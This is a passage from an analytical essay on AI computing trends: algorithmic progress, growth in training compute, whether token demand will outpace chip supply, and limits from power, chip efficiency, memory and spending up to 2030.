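Training requirements show the same split. Better methods and data reduce the operations needed to train a model of a given ability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Measuring this over several years is difficult because models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to place the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI then combined the scores with estimates of training compute to separate the effect of more computing from that of better software. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach the same ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later.

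Other estimates of the annual decline in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability differ widely. A 2024 paper on data from 2012 to 2023 put it at about threefold for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, put it at 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It drew a line through the models that had used the least computing yet to reach each level of ability. The result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that probably used far more computing than a better method would have needed, which makes later models look extremely efficient. Sixfold seems a reasonable middle estimate, but it applies to training, so a forecaster can't use it directly as the decline in the computing needed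 to run a model.

Meanwhile, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's trend. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together would allow 5.2-fold yearly growth in computing, close to Epoch AI's figure.

Training compute has therefore grown faster than the capacity of the largest AI data centre, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2024. Developers can cover the difference, a factor of 1.5 a year, by training for longer or across several sites. If they only trained for longer, a three-month run would grow to a year in a little over three years. Few developers would wait that long for a model, so fivefold annual growth probably can't continue unless data centres grow faster.

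Growth in AI's computing needs may already have weakened. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about nine hours at its peak 8-bit speed. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, though he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

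Two other sources agree that bigger training runs are not the main cause of recent progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining has improved again since then, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity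 on a small amount of text.

### Longer prompts and more calls

Training has no deadline, so it affects real-time service mainly by competing for the same chips. The computing needed to run models is rising because each task now involves more tokens.

A study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, found that the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. In the coding sessions used for SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, or about 24 times as much input and half as much output. In 44 percent of these sessions, the agent started subagents, which each handle part of the job and make their own requests.

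Most of that input is repeated. In the methodology's example of a 20-request session, the last request reads 234,900 tokens from stored context, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Counting all 236,900 tokens equally would greatly overstate the arithmetic required.

Coding sessions are an extreme case, but agents now account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a November 2026 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that agents generated 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in February 2026 and had since grown 37-fold, compared with 5-fold for human traffic. Menlo Ventures owns a stake in OpenRouter and describes it as only one channel. Quilici and colleagues say long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of models in commercial use across the wider market.

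The heaviest known users are AI researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, up 105 percent. Growth like this can't last long, because at 62 percent a month the median would reach about $780,000 a day within a year.

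### How many tokens the chips could write

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared all this demand with the world's supply of computing. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72. These chips, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

The estimate multiplies the output of one rack, about 400,000 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, by the number of racks. The chips would fill about 47,000 racks, so even if the GB300s were no faster, they would produce 19 billion tokens per second, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 billion. With 128,000-token prompts, Epoch AI's figure falls to 500 million, because processing the longer prompts takes far more arithmetic. The range is equivalent to between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per month for each person in the world.

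Epoch AI estimates that this supply grows 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as computing power. Memory bandwidth has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but the slower of the two limits supply in the long run.

The low end of the range is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn in which the chips process all 128,000 tokens of the prompt from scratch. If most of the conversation is already in memory, bandwidth becomes the limit. A rack could then serve about 890 users at once, each with 128,000 tokens of context and receiving 35 tokens per second, by the same memory arithmetic as for 262,000-token conversations. All the racks together would generate about 1.5 billion tokens per second, three times the low estimate.

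The estimate also omits about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it includes some chips that are used for other work, such as training and experiments. Epoch AI lists other uses, including image and sound generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. These errors work in opposite directions, and it is unclear how far they cancel out.

### How many tokens people want

Nobody measures the demand for tokens directly, so Epoch AI used four substitutes. Two are based on tokens that companies have already processed. The other two extrapolate from one company's use to the software engineers who use AI every day, about 14 million people (47 percent of an estimated 30 million).

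| Proxy | Reported figure | Output tokens per second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all platforms | 1.2 billion tokens per second, input and output | 130 million | Assumes eight input tokens for each output token |
| All providers, estimated by the research newsletter Exponential View | 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter | About 560 million at the same ratio | Sizes of the models are unknown |
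| Engineers using AI as Meta's staff do | 60 trillion tokens a month for 85,000 employees | About 160 million | Assumes 25 input tokens for each output token |
| Engineers using AI as some at Apple may | Up to $300 a day each | 0.8 billion at Claude Opus 4.7's prices, 4 billion at Kimi K2.6's | A spending limit, not measured use |

Epoch AI rounds the two estimates for engineers to a range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It estimates from the first two rows that demand is growing about 10-fold a year.

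The demand estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. Meta's total of about 23.5 million tokens per employee per day includes about 900,000 output tokens at Epoch AI's ratio of 25 to 1, but only about 73,000 at the median AgentX request's ratio of 320 to 1. Using the AgentX ratio lowers the bottom of the demand range from roughly 160 million output tokens per second to 13 million. Requests with that ratio would still need a lot of memory and some prompt processing, so output tokens are a poor unit for comparing agents with other users.

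The growth rate is also uncertain because it depends on the starting month. According to Google's announcements, collected by Heffernan, the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. That is almost 50-fold growth in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. Measured from July 2025, when Google reported 980 trillion, growth to May 2026 works out to about 4.1-fold a year, which is not far above Epoch AI's 3.4-fold growth in supply.

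### Does a shortage follow?

If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold a year. If demand is a fifth of supply now, it will be about three fifths of supply after one year, 1.7 times supply after two, and five times supply after three. The crossing formula gives the time until demand overtakes supply from any starting ratio. The table uses Epoch AI's ranges for supply and demand and counts from about the end of 2025.

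| Prompt length and level of demand | Supply divided by demand at the start | Wait if demand grows 10-fold a year | Wait if demand grows 6.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, 200 million per second | 100 | 4.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 8,000 tokens, 4 billion per second | 5 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 128,000 tokens, 200 million per second | 2.5 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 128,000 tokens, 4 billion per second | 0.125 | Already short | Already short |

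Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for long prompts. The table supports the claim about long prompts better than the claim that a crunch is near. Prompt length matters more than the growth rate, but the two rows for long prompts depend on the low supply estimate, which assumes that chips reprocess every prompt in full. If supply were three times as high, the wait in the third row would lengthen from 10 months to almost two years, though the wait in the last row would still be short.

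More fundamentally, the 10-fold growth rate comes from tokens that companies actually served, which can't outgrow the machines for long. If tokens grew 10-fold in a year while computing power grew 3.4-fold, then either chips had been idle or the average token took less computing power to produce, for example because more requests went to small models or reused stored context. The record therefore shows that operators kept up with a fast rise in tokens. The crunch argument depends on how many more tokens customers would have bought from a large model at the old price, and the record gives little information about that.

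Spending on computing, another indicator of demand, is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both growth rates are far below 10-fold, even after allowing for a 50% annual gain in chip performance per dollar.

### Capacity for agents has grown faster than computing power

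The supply side of the comparison also changed after May. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li measured this capacity with the Inference Performance Index, Epoch AI's rating of chips for long conversations.

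The difference comes mainly from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which have more memory and faster links between chips than the previous generation. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the Blackwell family accounted for about 73 percent of the world's capacity for agents by mid-2026 but only 50 percent of its peak computing power. A supply estimate based on FLOP/s alone would have missed almost half of the year's growth.

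If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply grows 4.6-fold, the wait in the table's third row lengthens from 10 months to 14, but demand divided by supply still more than doubles each year. If demand instead grows about 4.1-fold a year, as Google's tokens have since July 2025, supply for agents would be growing slightly faster than demand. The evidence so far therefore doesn't settle whether the gap is widening.

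The 4.6-fold growth rate is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, and the growth rate of the total stock tends towards that of sales. Much of the past year's gain also came from one change of chip generation. The index rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but it rises only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to NVIDIA's next chip, the VR200. If supply grew 3.3-fold a year and demand grew 10-fold, the ratio of demand to supply would again triple every year.

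### How price, rationing and smaller models close the gap

In practice, the ratio of demand to supply can't keep tripling, because that would require prices and models to stay the same. When demand for tokens exceeds what the chips can produce, operators have several ways to bring the two back into balance.

Companies that can't meet demand for tokens can raise the price. If each doubling of the price halved the number of tokens customers bought, tripling the price would end a threefold shortage. Older abilities could still get cheaper. If the price of a fixed result would otherwise fall 13-fold in a year, it would still fall more than fourfold after the tripling.

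So far the evidence for rising prices is weak. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. That is evidence against a severe shortage, but list prices don't reflect every increase. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at quieter times. Subscribers who get fewer tokens for the same fee pay more per token, even though the published price hasn't changed.

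Operators can also get more output from each chip by serving every user more slowly. In SemiAnalysis' measurements of DeepSeek R1, cutting each user's speed from 91 to 18 tokens per second nearly doubled the output per chip. When the ratio of demand to supply triples every year, that gain offsets only about seven months of growth. The slower speed is also below the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI assumes users expect, so for a real-time application it may be worse than a higher price.

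Using smaller models frees up far more capacity. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Li that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Switching to DeepSeek V4 Pro would multiply capacity by more than 30, enough to absorb about three years of tripling. The smaller model is less capable, but a model of its size will do more each year as requirements fall. Epoch AI expects the largest models to be used for work valuable enough to justify their price, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

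A shortage would therefore affect real-time applications unevenly. A voice assistant that only has to stay as good as it is today needs less computing every year, and its operator can move it to a smaller, faster model. A coding agent whose users always want the newest model needs more computing every year. In a shortage, those users would have to outbid other customers for the same chips or accept slower answers, even if the total computing supply more than doubled that year.

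## What could slow the growth of the machines?

Whether supply keeps up with demand depends on how long the machines keep improving. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, and Pilz and colleagues extended that trend and those in chip numbers, cost and power to June 2030. The leading machine would then have a peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at FP16, two million chips, hardware worth $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts (GW), about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues also give a value for each year, so readers can check the extrapolation against newer machines.

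### The extrapolation so far

Colossus 2 is the best check on the projection for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $35.8 billion and has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the 1.5 million in its summary of trends. Blackwell chips equivalent to that many H100s have a peak of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s at FP16. The computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues include cooling and power conversion in their power figures, and Epoch AI's usual allowance for these would bring the total to about 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI earlier estimated that computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of a typical site, which would be $24 billion here.

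| Date | Extrapolation | Built or planned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 300,000 chips, 0.6 GW, $14 billion | Colossus 2: 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 440,000 chips, 1.3 GW, $24 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 800,000 chips, 2 GW, $50 billion | Meta's Hyperion site: 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 420,000 chips and 2 GW, if Meta uses Rubin chips |
| June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, 2 million chips, 9 GW, $200 billion | OpenAI's Ohio campus: 5 to 6 GW, if construction proceeds evenly |

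Colossus 2 is about a year ahead of the extrapolation, but the lead will probably shrink. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no much larger site will open until the second half of 2027, and that the largest site will be back on trend when two very large ones open around the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) has since cut the projection for one of them, QTS Cedar Rapids, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. The projection for the other, Hyperion, is still 3.7 million.

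That figure is higher than the 3 million extrapolated for June 2028, but the two use different precisions. Epoch AI counts 8-bit speed, and its projections imply that one Rubin chip equals almost nine H100s. At FP16, Rubin is only about four times as fast as an H100. If Meta fills Hyperion with Rubin chips, the site will exceed the extrapolation at 8 bits but reach only a little over half of it at FP16.

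The number of chips is the easiest requirement to meet. Pilz and colleagues expected the world to produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a machine with two million would take between 1 and 27 percent of them. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Each chip in the machine would have to run at 10^16 FLOP/s at FP16, 2.5 times Rubin's speed. This is plausible for 2030, since NVIDIA's chips became four times as fast at FP16 between the H200 and Rubin.

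### Power

A machine's performance is its power multiplied by its energy efficiency in FLOP/s per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that the power demand of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.0-fold a year, while their efficiency improved 1.34-fold. (These multiply to 2.7 instead of the 2.5-fold annual growth in performance because each trend comes from a separate fit.) At constant power, the efficiency gains would double performance every 2.4 years, but the trend is a doubling every nine months. Owners have made up the difference by using more power. Summit needed 13 MW in 2019, Colossus needed 300 MW in 2025, and Colossus 2 needs more than four times as much as Colossus.

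The same arithmetic applies to scientific machines. LineShine draws 42.22 MW, according to Tom's Hardware, which works out to 52 gigaflop/s per watt at FP64. A zettaflop/s machine that efficient would need about 19 GW. AMD estimates only half a gigawatt, assuming that efficiency doubles every 2.2 years and reaches 2,140 gigaflop/s per watt by 2035 (Tom's Hardware, *AMD says zettascale supercomputers will need half a gigawatt to operate*). That is growth of 1.37 times a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues measured. At AMD's rate, efficiency would reach 2,140 gigaflop/s per watt in about 2038 starting from LineShine, or in 2034 starting from the most efficient machine of 2023, which achieved 65 gigaflop/s per watt.

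Sites under construction can supply the power that the extrapolation requires for 2028. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 MW for computing hardware by the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. The largest site would have to more than triple in two years to reach 9 GW by June 2030.

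The biggest announced campus is on a slower schedule. OpenAI (2026) has agreed to lease about 8 GW of capacity for computing hardware in Pike County, Ohio. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, mostly over existing power lines, and construction will continue through 2032. If the rest arrives in equal yearly steps, the campus will have about 4.4 GW for hardware in 2030, or 5 to 6 GW with cooling. The later stages need new power plants and transmission lines. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives costs of $33 billion for a power plant and $4.2 billion for the lines.

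SpaceX wants up to 6 GW for another campus, in Cochise County, Arizona. The state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a December 9 vote on it, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). In a Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, but the map lists only eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects against 96 running or under construction.

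Slow grid upgrades can also delay very large sites. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon point out in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that a company can design and build a data centre in a few months, while grid upgrades often take much longer. Unless the owner also builds a power station, the grid connection fixes the machine's power years before anyone chooses its chips. Some owners use gas turbines to avoid the wait, and Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 is based partly on the turbines that supply it.

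A real-time service does not need 9 GW in one place, because copies of a model can answer different users from different sites. Developers can also split training across sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues expect limited power to push more companies to do this, so total electricity may matter more than the size of any one site.

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres that together can draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. If their computing power grew 2.5-fold and their efficiency 1.34-fold each year, they would need about 250 GW by late 2030. Efficiency at 8 bits may improve faster. Epoch AI's projections for Hyperion imply a gain of about 1.55-fold a year over Colossus 2, which would lower the requirement to about 140 GW. Power companies would have to add electricity for AI far faster than they do now to meet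 either requirement.

### How much more efficient can chips become?

When a bit changes on a chip, a transistor charges or discharges a short length of wire. The energy this takes is roughly proportional to the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Each generation of chips used to run at a lower voltage, which cut this energy sharply, but voltages stopped falling around 2004.

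Fetching numbers from memory takes more energy than doing arithmetic on them, because longer wires hold more charge. This was the obstacle in Kogge's exascale study. In *Predicting the Future of Supercomputing*, Atchley, Badia and colleagues (2025) expect most future performance gains to come from putting more silicon into each package, which also increases power and cost. NVIDIA's B200, for example, draws 1,000 watts, while the A100, the company's leading chip about five years earlier, drew 400.

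Colossus 2 uses about 1.2 picojoules (1.2 × 10^-12 joules) per FP16 operation at peak speed, counting cooling. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for an operation that erases 16 bits is about 25 million times lower. Today's kinds of chips can't come near that minimum because they have to charge wires at voltages high enough to avoid errors.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a more realistic limit for chips made with today's type of transistor. They added up the least energy needed to switch transistors, charge wires and cover the current that leaks through transistors when they are off. The total implied that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency grew 1.34-fold a year, chips would reach this limit after 18 years, in the early 2040s. Physical limits therefore probably won't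 end the trend by 2030, though progress could slow well before chips reach the limit as each further gain becomes harder.

Lower precision has also improved performance, but most of that gain has already been made. Going from FP64 to FP4 halves the number of bits four times. Two more halvings would leave one bit per number, and models lose accuracy as precision falls. Developers who train at 16 bits can still gain from moving to 8 or fewer, but they can make each step only once.

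### Memory

Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model can generate text for each user, as in the Kimi K2.6 example, so its growth matters as much as growth in FLOP/s. The table shows how NVIDIA's chips have changed, using the peak speeds that Dongarra and colleagues list. The last column is memory bandwidth divided by FP16 speed.

| Chip | FP64 | FP16 | Memory bandwidth | Bytes per 1,000 FP16 operations |
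|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 teraflop/s | 989 teraflop/s | 4.8 terabytes/s | 4.9 |
| B200 | 40 teraflop/s | 2,250 teraflop/s | 8 terabytes/s | 3.6 |
| Vera Rubin | 33 teraflop/s | 4,000 teraflop/s | 22 terabytes/s | 5.5 |

Memory bandwidth fell behind arithmetic speed in the B200 and caught up in Rubin, except at 8-bit precision. The H200 can read 2.4 bytes for every 1,000 8-bit operations, while Rubin, which is about nine times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, can read only about 1.3. Models that run at low precision have smaller weights to read, which offsets part of the decline.

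Fast memory is difficult to add because it depends on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Atchley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that high-bandwidth memory was "neither cheap nor plentiful", and supply has since tightened. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market research firm IDC estimates supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of all memory capacity.

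The shortage has affected scientific computing, and the TOP500's organisers blame it for the record low number of new systems in November 2026. The Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, kept the same leader that month, according to ITPro. A lack of parts delays machines but does not necessarily prevent them from being built, so growth may resume once supply eases.

A memory shortage could also make FLOP/s a worse guide to real-time service. Chip makers short of memory could still sell fast chips with less memory per FLOP/s. Total FLOP/s would then keep rising on schedule, but the number of long conversations the chips could serve at once would rise more slowly.

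### Chips that science did not choose

The table of NVIDIA chips also shows FP64 performance falling by half while FP16 performance quadrupled. Dongarra and colleagues attribute this to the size of the AI market. Scientific computing used to influence chip design by buying the first and largest machines, but AI companies now buy far more and want low-precision arithmetic. Some, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips and don't sell most of them to outsiders. The three researchers call scientific computing "a specialized, policy-driven niche" that has to rely on hardware built for other customers.

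*HPC Forecast* argued in 2023 that buying a $500 million supercomputer every five years gives a government little influence over vendors. The four largest American cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, according to Quartz. At that rate, they spend $500 million in less than half a day.

Scientists also pay more for FP64 performance. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* attributes part of the increase to AI demand for graphics chips, and expects $200 million to buy far less FP64 computing on coming machines than it did with El Capitan. The article guesses that two planned American machines, Solstice and Discovery, would together cost $10 billion, more than the $8.24 billion annual budget of the Department of Energy's science office. The government would therefore have to rent part of them. These prices are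 very uncertain, and the article also mentions a report that Discovery might cost only $500 million.

Some scientific programs can use AI chips through the same mixed-precision method as HPL-MxP, and others can imitate higher precision by combining several low-precision operations. Atchley and colleagues caution that this imitation works only for multiplying matrices and takes up 30 to 50 percent of a machine's memory, which is the resource in shortest supply.

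Dongarra and colleagues want researchers to use hardware built for the AI market while governments pay for large prototypes and for a programme to cut the energy needed for each reliable scientific result about 100-fold. They would also judge machines by that energy instead of by peak FLOP/s. If they are right about the market, FP64 speed will grow more slowly than AI performance even when AI companies are building at full pace. A brain simulation or any other application that needs FP64 would then reach real time later than a forecast based on AI supercomputers suggests.

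### Money

How much computing power a budget buys depends on the price of chips. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improved about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so lower precision alone doesn't count as an improvement.

Performance per dollar improved unevenly, growing only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A forecast based on either period alone would have been badly wrong about the other. Price also depends on the buyer. One of Google's chips has the highest performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, about 2.6 times the average, partly because Google pays only the manufacturing cost while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit margin.

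The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Computing power per dollar has grown only 1.49-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which add up to about $39 billion of AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. By those estimates, spending grew about 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025.

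A trend that depends on rising budgets slows down when budgets stop rising. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on chips. If it spends the same amount the next year, it can buy about 1.5 times as much computing power, because the chips are better. To buy 2.5 times as much, it has to spend about $170 billion, and it has to spend about $280 billion the year after that to repeat the increase.

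Spending is still rising quickly, but more slowly than before. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 84 percent in 2025, and Quartz cites a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, an increase of 45 to 70 percent. If spending then grew 70 percent a year, the four companies would spend more than $5 trillion in 2030 alone. Quartz also cites a McKinsey estimate that the world's data centres will need a total of $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030. Spending therefore probably can't keep growing this fast until 2030.

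Some of the future spending is already under contract. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* cites a count by the credit-rating firm Moody's that, at the end of 2025, the five biggest cloud companies had signed $662 billion of leases that had not yet started. Leases at Blackstone, one of the large landlords, typically run for 15 to 20 years. These contracts should keep construction going for a few years even if sentiment changes, but the companies will still owe rent if revenue disappoints.

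A fall in demand for AI would hurt OpenAI and its chip supplier, NVIDIA, at the same time, because both have financial commitments to the same campus in Ohio. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development*, cites a report that the campus could cost as much as $500 billion. OpenAI will pay as each part becomes available, using revenue and money from investors. NVIDIA is guaranteeing part of the financing and could reportedly owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandoned the lease and the owner had to sell the site at a loss.

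Investors became more cautious in autumn 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, which matters more for OpenAI than for a company that can pay for its chips from profits. But shares can fall and recover without any change in construction, so a two-month decline is weak evidence that the growth in computing power is ending.

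### Will the trend hold until 2030?

Some evidence suggests the growth could continue. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2025 that chip production and funding could support the trend until 2030, and the leading machine of 2026 was larger than they had projected. To reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s by June 2030, the largest site now has to grow only about 2.1-fold a year from Colossus 2. The power supply needed for 2028 is under construction, and companies can spread their machines across several sites if no single site can get 9 GW.

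The reasons to expect a slowdown mostly apply after 2028. Pilz and colleagues thought power would probably become the main constraint, and the announced campuses would supply perhaps two thirds of the 9 GW at a single site by 2030. Budgets would also have to keep growing from a much higher base. The table starts from Colossus 2 in mid-2026 and shows when the largest machine would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s if one source of growth weakened immediately.

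| What changes | Growth per year | Date of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5× | Late 2029 |
| Power per site doubles every two years instead of every year | 1.9× | Early 2031 |
| Budgets stop rising, and only value for money improves | 1.49× | Late 2033 |
| Power per site stops rising, and only efficiency improves | 1.34× | Mid-2036 |

Growth is unlikely to stop immediately, because sites already under construction will add both power and spending until about 2028. More plausibly, it will stay near the old rate until then and gradually fall towards the lower rates. If the largest machine reached 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s at FP16 in mid-2028 and then grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach 2 × 10^22 in mid-2031, only about a year after the extrapolated date. If budgets stopped rising in 2028, it would reach that level in 2033.

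A slowdown would matter most for applications that need an entire machine, such as a detailed brain simulation, and much less for a voice assistant that needs a small share of one rack.
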